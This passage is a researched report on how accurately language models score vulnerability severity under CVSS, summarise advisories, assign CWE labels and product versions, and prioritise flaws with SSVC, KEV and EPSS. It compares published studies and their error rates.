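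The CVSS rules limit how far a scorer may follow such a chain. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, tells scorers to count only a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives the example of a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. The flaw scores 7.5, for the loss of confidentiality alone, because the scorer doesn't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. Counting a full takeover would raise the score to 9.8. But if the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine, the takeover counts, because the attacker can log out and log back in as the administrator.

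So following a chain is sometimes correct, but the scorer has to judge whether the facts support the next step. A phrase such as "could lead to" in a report doesn't show that they do.

#### Large harm read as a change of scope

The Scope metric records whether an attack crosses from one security authority, such as a web application, into another, such as a visitor's browser. It does not measure how bad the damage is. The researchers tested the models on this distinction with an example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the system files on the computer. The specification scores it as Scope Unchanged, because Word and those files are under the same authority. All eight models answered Changed.

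This mistake can change a flaw's severity level. For example, suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw once a victim clicks a link, with the maximum damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The flaw scores 8.8 (High) if Scope is Unchanged and 9.6 (Critical) if Scope is Changed.

A newer model got the Word example right, but the example appears verbatim in a public document, so the model may have memorized it. Models also make the opposite mistake, as Pan and colleagues found with stored cross-site scripting.

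#### Missing facts read as the worst case

One of the Huntr reports described a flaw in a library, which is code that other programs use, but didn't establish which programs would call the vulnerable function. If a program passes data from the internet to that function, anyone online may be able to attack it, but if only local programs call it, the attacker needs access to the machine first. Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model that the researchers used in a small follow-up, scored the flaw 9.8 from this report and 7.8 from a rewritten version that described a local caller. The older models often wrote that a report was incomplete and then rated it higher, and GPT-4o gave caution as its reason.

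It is debatable whether this is an error. Feng and colleagues say that CVSS treats missing information as unknown. But FIRST tells people who score a library to assume the "reasonable worst-case implementation scenario". For a flaw in an image-conversion library, for example, they should assume that programs will feed the library untrusted images from the network, and state that assumption. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, NVD analysts choose the worst-case values when a vendor withholds details, and a flaw published with no details at all gets a 10.0.

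A model that fills gaps this way may therefore be following a habit of the people whose scores it learned from. But the rule for libraries is narrower than the models' behaviour, because it covers only reasonable uses of the code and doesn't justify raising the score whenever a report is vague.

The types of flaw that were hardest for models fit this explanation. Median accuracy across all the prompted and fine-tuned models was 28.6% for flaws that let attackers upload dangerous files and 62.5% for access-control flaws. The harm from an uploaded file depends on whether the server will run it, which reports often leave out. Most types had fewer than 20 reports, so small differences between them mean little.

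### Rewriting the report before scoring it

All three confusions come partly from how people write reports, so Feng and colleagues designed a form that separates the evidence from the finder's claims.

| What goes in the field | Metrics it helps to score |
|---|---|
| The affected component and the security authority it runs under | Scope |
| Where the attack enters, who controls the input and, for a library, who would realistically call it | Attack Vector, Privileges Required |
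| Conditions for the attack, such as a setting, a login or an action by a victim | Attack Complexity, Privileges Required, User Interaction |
| What the flaw lets the attacker do | Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability |
| What the finder's demonstration actually did | Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability |
| Further consequences the finder claims, quoted exactly | None |
| Facts the report doesn't establish, listed for each metric | Any |
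| A summary of the evidence, without exploit code | None |

Leaving out the exploit code also matters for security. An undisclosed report describes a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, so vendors are reluctant to send it to an outside company's model.

The researchers tried the form on four reports, including the path traversal and the library flaw above. A model that had not seen the published scores filled in the form for each report. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 then scored both the original reports and the completed forms. Opus also had the CVSS specification and a tool for running calculations.

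#### The changed e-mail address

One of the four reports showed that a website let users change the e-mail address on an account without entering the password. When Opus read the original report, it reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, which the finder had not claimed. Opus rated the loss of confidentiality and integrity High, for a score of 6.1. When it read the completed form, it still mentioned a possible takeover but rated both losses Low, for a score of 4.2.

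The form lowered the score but not the severity level, since both scores are in the Medium band. Under the CVSS formula, lowering only those two ratings would have brought the score down to about 3.5, so Opus must also have rated at least one other metric as more severe. An earlier version of the form had stated that the finder did not claim a takeover, and with that version Opus gave 2.4. That one remark by the model filling in the form therefore made a difference of 1.8 points, almost as much as the 1.9 points between the original report and the final form.

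It also isn't clear which score was best. The NVD gives this flaw 3.5. Huntr gives it 8.1 because the vector agreed on there includes the takeover. The form moved Opus's score closer to the NVD's and further from Huntr's.

#### Other effects of the form

The form also lowered Opus's score for the path traversal, from 9.1 to 7.5. But separating evidence from claims can make a model too cautious. Haiku scored the path traversal at only 4.0, because it counted the file the demonstration created and ignored the attacker's ability to overwrite others. CVSS has no exact rule for how far a score should go beyond the effect of a harmless demonstration toward the worst that might follow.

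The prompt let both models mark a metric as undetermined, and both did so for Attack Vector and Privileges Required on all three library reports, with or without the form. With the form, Haiku marked 26 metrics as undetermined across the four reports, up from 10 without it. These marks show a reviewer which facts are missing, but someone still has to find those facts or choose an assumption.

A form can also be gamed, because finders whose pay depends on severity would know which field to exaggerate. The researchers had a model fill in the form, so they have no evidence yet on how finders would use it.

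### Do newer models make the same errors?

None of the eight models in the main test was a leading model in late 2026. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because accuracy didn't rise with capability among the models they tested. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, did worse than GPT-4o. These results are weak evidence about models released more than a year later. The follow-up with Opus shows that a 2026 model can still infer harm that a finder never claimed, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. Opus did get all its arithmetic right, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and the large Llama both gave 9.8 for a vector that scores 10.0.

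Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, also seems to err towards higher ratings, although its task was different. It searched source code and rated the flaws it found. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers 27 of its findings that had received CVE identifiers by May 2026. The model had rated eight of them Critical, 15 High, four Medium and none Low. Independent scorers and the software's maintainers rated one Critical, 16 High, eight Medium and two Low. The ratings differed for 14 flaws, and the model's rating was higher for 13 of them.

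One of these flaws was in the workflow program Temporal. The model described an attacker taking control of other users' workflows and rated the flaw Critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 because the attacker would already need to have a privileged internal credential. As with the library report, the score depended on how people run the software, which is hard to tell from the code.

Anthropic's own check looks much better. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the severity rating in about 90% of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*. The two results are compatible, because contractors who see the model's rating and argument may be inclined to agree, and they know less than the maintainers about how people use the software. Maintainers may also prefer a lower rating for their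 own product. Neither set of flaws was necessarily typical, and Echo, which compiled the figures on the 27, sells supply-chain security.

### How consistent are the human scores?

All these tests treat a human score as the right answer, but people often disagree with their own earlier scores. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% gave a different severity level.

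That figure counts people who changed either of their two ratings. Of the 118 ratings, 51 changed, or 43%. The researchers had also picked difficult cases. Two of the four flaws in the follow-up were absent safeguards that some participants didn't consider flaws, and people had disagreed about the other two in the first survey. People would probably change fewer ratings for ordinary flaws.

People raised 27 ratings and lowered 24, so the changes had no clear direction. This inconsistency would add errors in both directions, so it can't explain why a model overrates 91% of reports.

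People also disagreed on individual metrics. For a flaw in Google Chrome that a malicious web page could trigger, about 70% chose Network as the attack vector and 30% chose Local. They disagreed more about Scope, where about 60% chose Unchanged for each of five flaws, although Changed was correct for two. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

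Organisations disagree as well. The NVD and Huntr scores differed for three of the four reports in the form experiment. One was the e-mail flaw. For the other two, the NVD gave 8.8 where Huntr gave 9.3, and 9.8 where Huntr gave 9.4. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared scores for roughly 44,000 CVEs that both the NVD and a CNA had scored by January 2025. The two scores differed for about 61%. The share falls to about 37% if the NVD's silence on a CNA's score counts as agreement. They found that agreement had improved since 2025.

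Not all of these differences are mistakes. A company that ships software with extra protection on by default can reasonably score a flaw in it lower than the NVD does. Incentives may explain other differences. Bug bounty platforms that issue CVEs were more likely than other CNAs to differ from the NVD on integrity and availability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that bug finders may stress certain kinds of harm to qualify for a reward, though they didn't test this.

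### Telling model error from human disagreement

Some of the models' errors are errors no matter which human score is used as the standard. It is wrong to score a vector 9.8 when it works out to 10.0, and the specification gives the answer to the Word example. The path traversal example is nearly as clear, because Huntr and the NVD published the same score for it.

Other errors would be unavoidable for anyone working from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft CVEs in which every entry had the same description, weakness type and product. Microsoft gave the entries different vectors in 75 of these groups, and the NVD did so in 62. Microsoft may have had good reasons that it didn't publish. A model that gives identical answers to identical text must get at least one entry wrong in each group where the vectors differ.

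A third kind of disagreement comes from policy, such as whether to assume that a library's input comes from the internet. An organisation can make its own scores consistent by applying one rule every time, but they will still differ from those of organisations that chose another rule. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of models trained on one organisation's scores can fall by as much as 40% when they are tested against another's. Qwen's 56.25% after fine-tuning may therefore partly reflect how well it learned the habits of bug bounty platforms.

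Nobody can yet say how much of the 50% error rate on the Huntr reports belongs to each kind, because each report has only one agreed vector. Feng and colleagues propose having several experts score every report independently and explain their choices. A model would then count as wrong only if its vector fell outside the range the experts could defend.

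## How reliable are machine summaries and extracted details?

An advisory often states which versions have a flaw and what an attacker needs to exploit it, so extracting these facts should take less judgement than scoring severity. Models still get some of them wrong. In a 2025 test, GPT-4 merged several descriptions of the same flaw, and 9% to 18% of the details it wrote contained something invented, depending on the type of detail. Small specialised models tested in 2026 matched the NVD's weakness type for 71% to 76% of flaws. In a 2025 test of product matching, nearly a quarter of the matches were wrong, although the system extracted names and versions from the text almost perfectly.

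| Job | A correct output | How researchers measure it | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the advisory in plain words | The source supports every claim, and no important condition is missing | People compare each claim with the source | Staff apply the wrong fix or misjudge who is at risk |
| Naming the weakness type (CWE) | The CWE entry that best fits the flaw | Share of answers that match the NVD's entry | Searches and statistics for that type miss the flaw |
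| Listing products and versions (CPE) | Every affected version and no others, under names that scanners recognise | Precision (how much of the list is right) and recall (how much of the right answer is on the list) | A missing version can leave a machine unpatched, and an extra one wastes time |

### Restating an advisory

The usual automatic measures of a summary count the words it shares with a reference text, which is a poor measure of whether the summary is true or useful. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot test at Microsoft in which a sparse summary outscored a detailed one that analysts preferred. Judging accuracy requires checking each claim, and few researchers have done this for advisories. No large published test appears to keep separate counts of invented version numbers, dropped preconditions and unsupported claims of exploitation.

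The closest test is by Han, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions*. Four public databases (the CVE list, IBM's X-Force, China's CNNVD and Japan's JVN) often describe the same flaw differently. The researchers had five models merge the descriptions into one statement for each of five details. For 100 CVEs, they compared every statement with the official records and counted it as fabricated if any part was invented.

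| Detail | Five models, plain prompt | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, guided prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | 18–23% | 18% | 10% |
| Impact | 15–24% | 15% | 9% |
| How the attack works | 12–25% | 12% | 6% |
| Type of flaw | 11–19% | 11% | 6% |
| Type of attacker | 9–17% | 9% | 5% |

The guided prompts roughly halved GPT-4's fabrications. They included templates for what each detail should contain and an estimate of how much distinct information the source sentences held.

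These rates are for single details, and a summary contains several. If GPT-4's errors with the plain prompt were independent, about half of its five-part summaries would contain at least one fabrication, though the share could be as low as 18% if the errors were concentrated in the same summaries. The other models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5. All five are well behind the models of late 2026, which probably fabricate less.

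The fabrication rate doesn't count omissions. CVE-2012-0045 is a flaw in KVM, software that runs virtual machines on Linux, and it affects only certain processor models in certain modes. GPT-4's merged version was "KVM fails to handle the 0f05 syscall opcode", which is true but leaves out both conditions. When the researchers told GPT-4 to reason step by step, it restored the modes but not the processor models. Omitting conditions like these makes a flaw look broader than it is. Omitting a version range is more dangerous because it makes the flaw look narrower.

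An imperfect summary can still help. Han and colleagues gave 12 graduate students flaws with one detail hidden and asked them to pick the hidden detail from five options. Students who saw only the CVE description scored 0.65 out of 1 and took 27 seconds per question. Those with all four databases scored 0.82 but took 42 seconds, while those with the merged summaries scored 0.86 in 28 seconds. With only four people in each group, this is weak evidence that merging saves time.

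Tests on threat reports, which describe attacks rather than flaws, offer some indirect evidence. In the Microsoft benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy when explaining how an incident happened, and GPT-4o averaged 3.5. When describing who was behind it, o3-mini averaged 3.7 and GPT-4o averaged 1.5. Another model gave these ratings, after two rounds of adjustment raised its agreement with human experts above 95%. The models also extracted technical traces of attacks, such as the hashes (digital fingerprints) of malicious files. About 82% of GPT-4o's extractions and 85% of o3-mini's were correct. In one error, a model reported the identifier of a code change as a file hash, which could send an analyst looking for a malicious file that doesn't exist.

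Newer models also leave things out. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned threat reports into playbooks for rehearsing the attacks. The playbooks included 52% of the attack techniques in the reports, and 74% of the techniques in the playbooks came from the reports. A playbook has a different purpose from a summary, so a summary by the same model might well be more complete.

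All these models were given the source text. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT only the identifiers of 100 real CVEs and asked for descriptions. A reviewer judged 96 of the answers believable, but 95 were unrelated to the real advisory. A team should therefore always supply the advisory, even though an attacker may have planted text in it to corrupt the summary.

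### Naming the weakness type

CWE is a hierarchy in which a broad entry such as "buffer overflow" contains more specific ones. If a model assigns the wrong entry to an advisory, the mistake rarely leaves a machine unpatched, but a team that searches its records for buffer overflows will miss any that the model filed under something else.

In their October 2026 study, Dixit and colleagues had the small model Phi-3.5-mini predict the CWE entry along with the CVSS vector. The other common test is CTIBench's root-cause task, in which a model reads 1,000 CVE descriptions and names a CWE entry for each. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (Mosievskiy, 2026) collects published results on this task and adds a specialised classifier with only 125 million parameters. The baseline in the table is the word-count classifier that Dixit and colleagues also used for severity.

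| Model and year of result | Test | Exact matches | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuned (2026) | 36,325 CVEs from 2024 | 70.9% | 67.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, not fine-tuned (2026) | 2,000 of the same CVEs | 25.7% | 66.2% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (2026) | CTIBench | 75.6% | Not reported |
| Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning (2026) | CTIBench | 75.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-4 (2024) | CTIBench | 72.0% | Not reported |
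| Llama 3.1 70B (2025) | CTIBench | 62.3% | Not reported |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | CTIBench | 36.1% | Not reported |

Mosievskiy estimated from a published chart that Google's Sec-Gemini v1 scored roughly 86% on CTIBench. Gemma 3 12B had the lowest CTIBench result in the table but the best severity result in Cisco's 2025 comparison, so a good score on one CTIBench task is weak evidence of a good score on the other. As with the severity task, Weerawardhena and colleagues found 75% to 92% of the root-cause questions in the Primus-Reasoning training set.

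Counting words works well because many descriptions name the weakness. For example, a description that contains "SQL injection" nearly always belongs under the SQL injection entry. Rare types are much harder to identify. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 correctly classified 7% of the 3,023 test CVEs whose type was outside the 100 most common in the training data, compared with about 77% of the rest. The word-count classifier got none of the rare ones right because the researchers had limited it to the 100 most common types.

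Exact matching also counts some reasonable answers as errors. The NVD filed an overflow in the robotics program RoboDK under the specific entry for heap overflows, while Phi-3.5 chose the broader "out-of-bounds write". On CTIBench, Mosievskiy's classifier often named a specific kind of overflow where the NVD had used the broad entry. If answers one level up or down the hierarchy count as correct, the classifier's accuracy rises from 75.6% to 86.5%.

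Some of the NVD's CWE labels are wrong. Mosievskiy had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label about 319,000 CVE descriptions for $395. Where the NVD also had a label, the two matched exactly for 73.1% of CVEs, or 84.5% allowing for the CWE hierarchy. Mosievskiy then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged Sonnet clearly more accurate in 72 and the NVD in three. But Mosievskiy was the only reviewer, isn't a CWE specialist, and read Sonnet's reasoning before deciding, so the review is good evidence that the NVD's labels contain errors but weaker evidence of how many.

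In other cases the description lacks the fact needed to label the flaw. One NVIDIA driver flaw "could allow an attacker unauthorized access to files", according to its description. The NVD labels it "out-of-bounds read", though nothing in the description suggests that. Phi-3.5 labeled it "exposure of sensitive information", which is a sensible reading of the description.

### Listing affected products and versions

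To produce a usable product list, a system has to find the product names and version numbers in the text, match each version to the right product, and convert the names to those that scanners use. Someone then has to compare the result with the software the organisation runs.

*VulCPE* (Jiang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that extracts vendors, products and versions, and matches flaws to whole systems. It uses extraction models trained on hand-labelled CVE reports rather than a general-purpose chatbot. Extraction had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 97.5%. Matching had a lower precision of 76.6%, with coverage of 92.6%, so good extraction doesn't guarantee a good match.

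Inconsistent vendor names are part of the problem. The researchers found variants for about half of the vendor names in the NVD's product data. Most of the variants they list differ only in capital letters, which software can easily fix. Others need research to determine, for example, whether "heimdal", "heimdalsecurity" and "heimdal_project" are the same vendor. Another problem is that about 15% of NVD entries apply only to a combination of products, such as an application running on a particular operating system. A product list that omits the combination will raise alerts on machines that are safe.

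Models can also misread a range they have extracted correctly. In *PentestEval* (2025), models judged that version 5.0.20 of ThinkPHP, a web framework, fell outside the range 5.0.0 ≤ ThinkPHP5 ≤ 5.0.23. They answered correctly when the researchers wrote "versions 5.0.0 through 5.0.23". Ordinary software can compare version numbers without this risk, just as it can calculate a CVSS score from a vector.

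Even if a model extracts the affected versions from an advisory accurately, they will be wrong if the advisory is wrong. A tool can identify them independently by starting from the code change that fixed the flaw, tracing the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them, and listing every release in between. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 tools that use this method or search old releases for similar code, testing them on 1,128 flaws in nine C and C++ projects. People had first determined the correct versions by hand, which took about half an hour per flaw.

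The best tool, VCCFinder, listed exactly the affected versions for 44.9% of the flaws, compared with 40.7% for LLM4SZZ, which uses Llama 3.1 70B. Because a missed version is a security risk and an extra one mainly means more work, the researchers also counted lists that included every affected version, even if they had extra ones. VCCFinder did this for 68.8% of flaws and LLM4SZZ for 58.9%, so LLM4SZZ missed at least one affected version for about four flaws in ten. Most of the flaws came from the Linux kernel, which has many parallel versions, so simpler projects may be easier.

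### Citing the supporting sentence

If a summary includes "affects versions before 4.2" with no source, a reviewer has to search the advisory to check it. If the model must quote the sentence it relied on, a text search can confirm that the sentence is in the advisory, and the reviewer only has to judge whether it supports the claim. This makes invented version numbers and unsupported claims of exploitation much easier to catch.

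Pan and colleagues tested EAVA, a system for CVSS scoring, in 2026. It uses a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to pick out clues from a bug report, explain what they imply and then choose a metric value. Eight security practitioners reviewed the 320 metric values it chose for 40 flaws. EAVA got 284 of the values right, and the reviewers rated its evidence useful for 275 of those.

The reviewers were much less successful at correcting its mistakes. They replaced only 12 of the 36 wrong values with the right one. For 18 of the remaining 24, the public information didn't settle the value or the NVD's own choice was doubtful, so the reviewers could reasonably have been expected to correct only the other six. All the reviewers saw the evidence, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without it.

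The evidence for the wrong answers was factual, but it was less relevant or left out something important. For one stored cross-site scripting flaw, a model described the attack correctly but chose the wrong value for Scope. When the researchers gave it the right value, it cited the same kind of attack as support. A reviewer who checks only that the quoted evidence is real would accept either answer.

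Citations also don't reliably reveal omissions. GPT-4's sentence about KVM doesn't mention processor models or modes, but it would pass a citation check because the CVE description it drew on doesn't mention them either. To find such omissions, a reviewer would have to highlight the source passages that the summary doesn't cite and look there for version numbers and conditions.

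## Can models decide which flaws to fix first?

Published tests don't yet show that a general-purpose language model can reliably decide which flaws to fix first. In an October 2025 study, the best of four small or older models chose the right level of urgency in 54% of cases, while always choosing the least urgent level would have been right in 79%. In another test, the free EPSS scores were far better than three chat models at identifying the flaws attackers would exploit. The most promising result comes from a medical device maker that trained a model on its own experts' past decisions.

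### Severity and urgency

A CVSS base score doesn't measure the chance of exploitation, as *Ties at the Top* (2026) notes, and attackers ignore most flaws. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) cites an analysis of 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly releases, of which only 13 were in KEV.

*Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) points out that a flaw's urgency depends on the affected machine and its surroundings as well as on the threat of attack. Even a perfect forecast of attacks would therefore not be enough to decide what to fix first. An organisation needn't act on a Critical flaw in a product it doesn't have, but it may need to fix a Medium flaw today if attackers are using it and can reach a machine that patients depend on. Ranking flaws by a model's own CVSS scores would add another problem, because models tend to overrate severity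 when they read full reports.

### An SSVC decision for a hospital server

SSVC combines facts about the flaw with facts about the organisation. Suppose a hospital stores its medical images on a server, and the vendor publishes an advisory about a flaw in it. The flaw lets anyone who can open the server's login page run commands as an administrator without an account. CISA added it to KEV yesterday. The example uses questions and possible answers from CISA's guide, as adapted in *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025).

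1. Exploitation: are attackers using the flaw? The possible answers are None, Public PoC (a proof of concept or a well-known method of attack is public) and Active. The KEV entry is credible evidence of real attacks, so the answer is Active.
2. Automatable: can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to exploiting it? Running commands without an account is one of the guide's examples of Yes.
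3. Technical Impact: does the attacker gain partial or total control? An administrator controls the whole server, so the answer is Total.
4. Mission & Wellbeing: how badly would an attack harm the organisation's work or people's health? Emergency doctors need the scans, and a delayed diagnosis could do irreversible harm, so the answer is High.

The outcome is Act, which means involving the hospital's leadership and fixing the flaw as soon as possible. The next most urgent outcome is Attend, which means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. With Track* and Track, the flaw can wait for the normal update, but Track* calls for closer monitoring.

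The answer to the first question is in KEV, and the answers to the second and third are in the advisory. The fourth depends on what the hospital uses the server for, which the vendor can't know. None of the four questions covers whether the server is reachable from the internet, although CISA's June 2026 directive does, so the hospital would have to check that separately.

The fourth answer can change the outcome a great deal. Al Haddad and colleagues worked out the SSVC outcome for three imaginary organisations, using 384 real flaws for which CISA had already answered the first three questions.

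| Organisation | Mission & Wellbeing | Track | Track* | Attend | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-town leisure centre | Low | 369 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Supermarket chain | Medium | 352 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| A country's only electricity generator | High | 185 | 136 | 44 | 16 |

Three flaws had no outcome because information was missing. Of the rest, 12 needed faster action at the leisure centre and 60 at the electricity company.

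### Four models, twelve prompting techniques

Al Haddad and colleagues then tested whether language models could answer the four questions. They used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. To save money, they left out the most expensive models of the time. The four they tested are far behind the models of late 2026.

Each prompt contained public information about one flaw and a sentence describing the organisation. The model answered the four questions, or wrote "Unknown", and ordinary software then applied the decision tree to get the outcome. The researchers tried 12 prompting techniques and ran every combination three times, which took 165,888 queries. They marked the first three answers against CISA's and the fourth against the level they had assigned to the organisation.

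Four of the twelve techniques gave the model worked examples: a single example, several examples, several with explanations, or examples that set out the reasoning step by step. The other eight used no examples. They included asking the model to plan first, to criticise and revise its own draft, or to imagine itself in a particular role.

This table gives each model's F1 score with its best prompt for that question. F1 combines how often a model's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

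| Question | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Automatable | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Technical Impact | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Mission & Wellbeing | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Including worked examples in the prompt made a large difference to some answers. On the Exploitation question, GPT-4o mini scored 0.16 with a plain prompt and 0.17 when told to think step by step, but 0.63 with examples that showed the reasoning. On the Mission & Wellbeing question, Gemini did worse with examples, scoring 0.32 to 0.33 with the four prompting techniques that used them and 0.39 to 0.43 with the other eight. A team would therefore need to test its prompt separately for each question.

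Exploitation had the highest score, but teams need a model least for that answer, because software can look it up in KEV and in public collections of exploit code.

Mission & Wellbeing had the lowest scores, even though the prompt contained the one fact that determined the right answer. The three organisations came up equally often, so guessing at random would score about 0.33 under the usual ways of averaging F1, and only Gemini scored higher. The models' outcomes barely changed with the organisation. Claude's answers led to Act in 62% of cases for both the leisure centre and the electricity company, when the correct shares were 0% and 4% respectively. The low scores may be partly due to the test, which counted High as correct for every flaw at the electricity company, however minor. A sensible analyst might disagree with that.

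#### How often the final decision was right

| Model | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.5% | 18.6% | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.6% | 43.4% | 4.5% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.5% | 28.7% | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.7% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% |

Always answering Track would have been right 78.7% of the time but would have missed every flaw that needed faster action, so raw accuracy means little here. Al Haddad and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement; 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the electricity company, the four models scored between 0.06 and 0.10. DeepSeek did somewhat better on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

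All four models overrated urgency more often than they underrated it. Some of this comes from the mix of cases, because a model can't underrate a flaw whose right answer is Track, the lowest rating. Gemini underrated about 60% of the flaws whose right answer was more urgent than Track. Many of those mistakes may be harmless, since most of those cases were Track*, which has the same deadline as Track. But a team couldn't assume that Gemini errs on the side of caution.

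#### Later tests

In a follow-up, *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, the same group (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the four models, leaving out DeepSeek. They compared the models' results on 192 flaws published before the models' training data ended with results on 192 published afterwards. The models tended to do better on the newer flaws, so memorised answers probably didn't inflate the results. The researchers suggest that outdated assessments in the training data misled the models about older flaws, but the two sets of flaws may also differ in other ways.

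*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies in November 2026. Seven dealt with prioritisation, and two of those were mainly about repairing flaws. None of the 23 ran a controlled comparison with human experts that measured analysts' decisions. No one appears to have published a test of a leading 2026 model on SSVC decisions. Such a model's decisions would probably depend more on a sentence about the organisation, but real organisations are harder to describe than a leisure centre.

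### A model trained on one company's decisions

Siemens Healthineers, which makes scanners and other medical equipment, gave its model much more local information. The company has about 1,700 products, most of them containing other suppliers' software. When a supplier announces a flaw in its software, the company has to work out whether the flaw affects each product that uses it. *CVE-LLM* (Ghosh, von Stockhausen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this adds up to about 1.7 million assessments a month.

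For each assessment, the model receives:

- the product's description and software version
- the supplier's notice, with its CVSS metrics
- the components that appear in both the product and the notice
- what an attacker would need, from a public catalogue of attack patterns

It then decides whether the flaw affects the product and, if not, gives a reason. It also writes separate comments for colleagues and customers, and fills in the CVSS environmental metrics, which adapt the severity score to the product's setting.

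One training example shows why the product matters. Intel announced a flaw in its storage software, CVE-2022-43456, that could give a local user extra privileges. The company's expert judged the risk to one product to be under control because its users needed a password and could open only one application, and nobody could reach its database remotely. Intel's notice contained none of these facts.

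Ghosh and colleagues started with MPT-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on 350,000 documents about software flaws, including 102,000 from inside the company, and then on examples made from about 208,000 expert assessments. Skipping the first stage lowered the model's score for judging whether a product was affected from 0.94 to 0.83.

| Output | 44,000 held-out test examples | 10,000 assessments after deployment |
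|---|---|---|
| Whether the product is affected | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Reason if it is not | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| CVSS environmental metrics | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Comment for colleagues | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Comment for customers | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The first three rows are F1 scores, calculated in a way that makes them equal to accuracy for a yes-or-no question. The last two measure how closely the model's wording matched an expert's. The post-deployment figures are the better guide because they cover new products and notices, whereas the researchers picked the test examples at random from past assessments.

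After deployment, the model was therefore wrong about whether a flaw affected a product in roughly one case in seven. Ghosh and colleagues don't report wrongly cleared products separately from wrongly flagged ones, although wrongly clearing a product is more dangerous. Experts check the model's assessments, but they prioritize products it marks as affected, so a product it wrongly clears may wait longer for a check. Experts can also fill in the form with the model's answer and then edit it, so some of the measured agreement may come from experts accepting answers they would not have given themselves.

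In its comments, the model sometimes invented or left out component names, affected versions and recommended updates. It also did worse on notices that covered several flaws. The experts' corrections go into the next round of training, which may reduce these errors.

This study leaves unclear how a general-purpose model would do with the same information. The researchers tried Llama 3 70B with relevant past cases added to the prompt, and it scored 0.25 on judging whether a product was affected. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the low score may reflect badly formatted answers or some other fault in the setup.

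### What a model adds to KEV and EPSS

Checking KEV is a simple lookup, and FIRST publishes new EPSS scores daily for free. EPSS uses more than 1,000 data points, such as the release of new attack tools, and doesn't need to interpret an advisory the way a chat model does.

The clearest head-to-head test is Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task*. The company gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 the public data on 50,000 CVEs and had them estimate the chance that attackers would exploit each one in the next 30 days. If a team could fix only 10% of all flaws, choosing at random would cover about 10% of the exploited ones. Choosing by GPT-4o mini's or Claude's estimates would cover about 20%, by Gemini's about 35%, and by EPSS scores 80%.

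Empirical Security isn't a neutral tester. It has its own prediction model, which it rates at 95%, and its co-founder Jay Jacobs is the first author of the paper that introduced EPSS. The comparison also gave the chat models much less information than EPSS, which draws on evidence of past attacks that a CVE record doesn't contain. The result shows that a team shouldn't replace EPSS with a chat model reading CVE records, but not how well a newer model would do with live threat data.

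The 50,000 sets of estimates cost $2,400 across the three models. Empirical Security calculates that scoring 250,000 CVEs every hour would cost $288,000 a day. EPSS itself updates only daily, and matching that schedule would cost $12,000 a day by the same calculation.

#### Beating EPSS without a chat model

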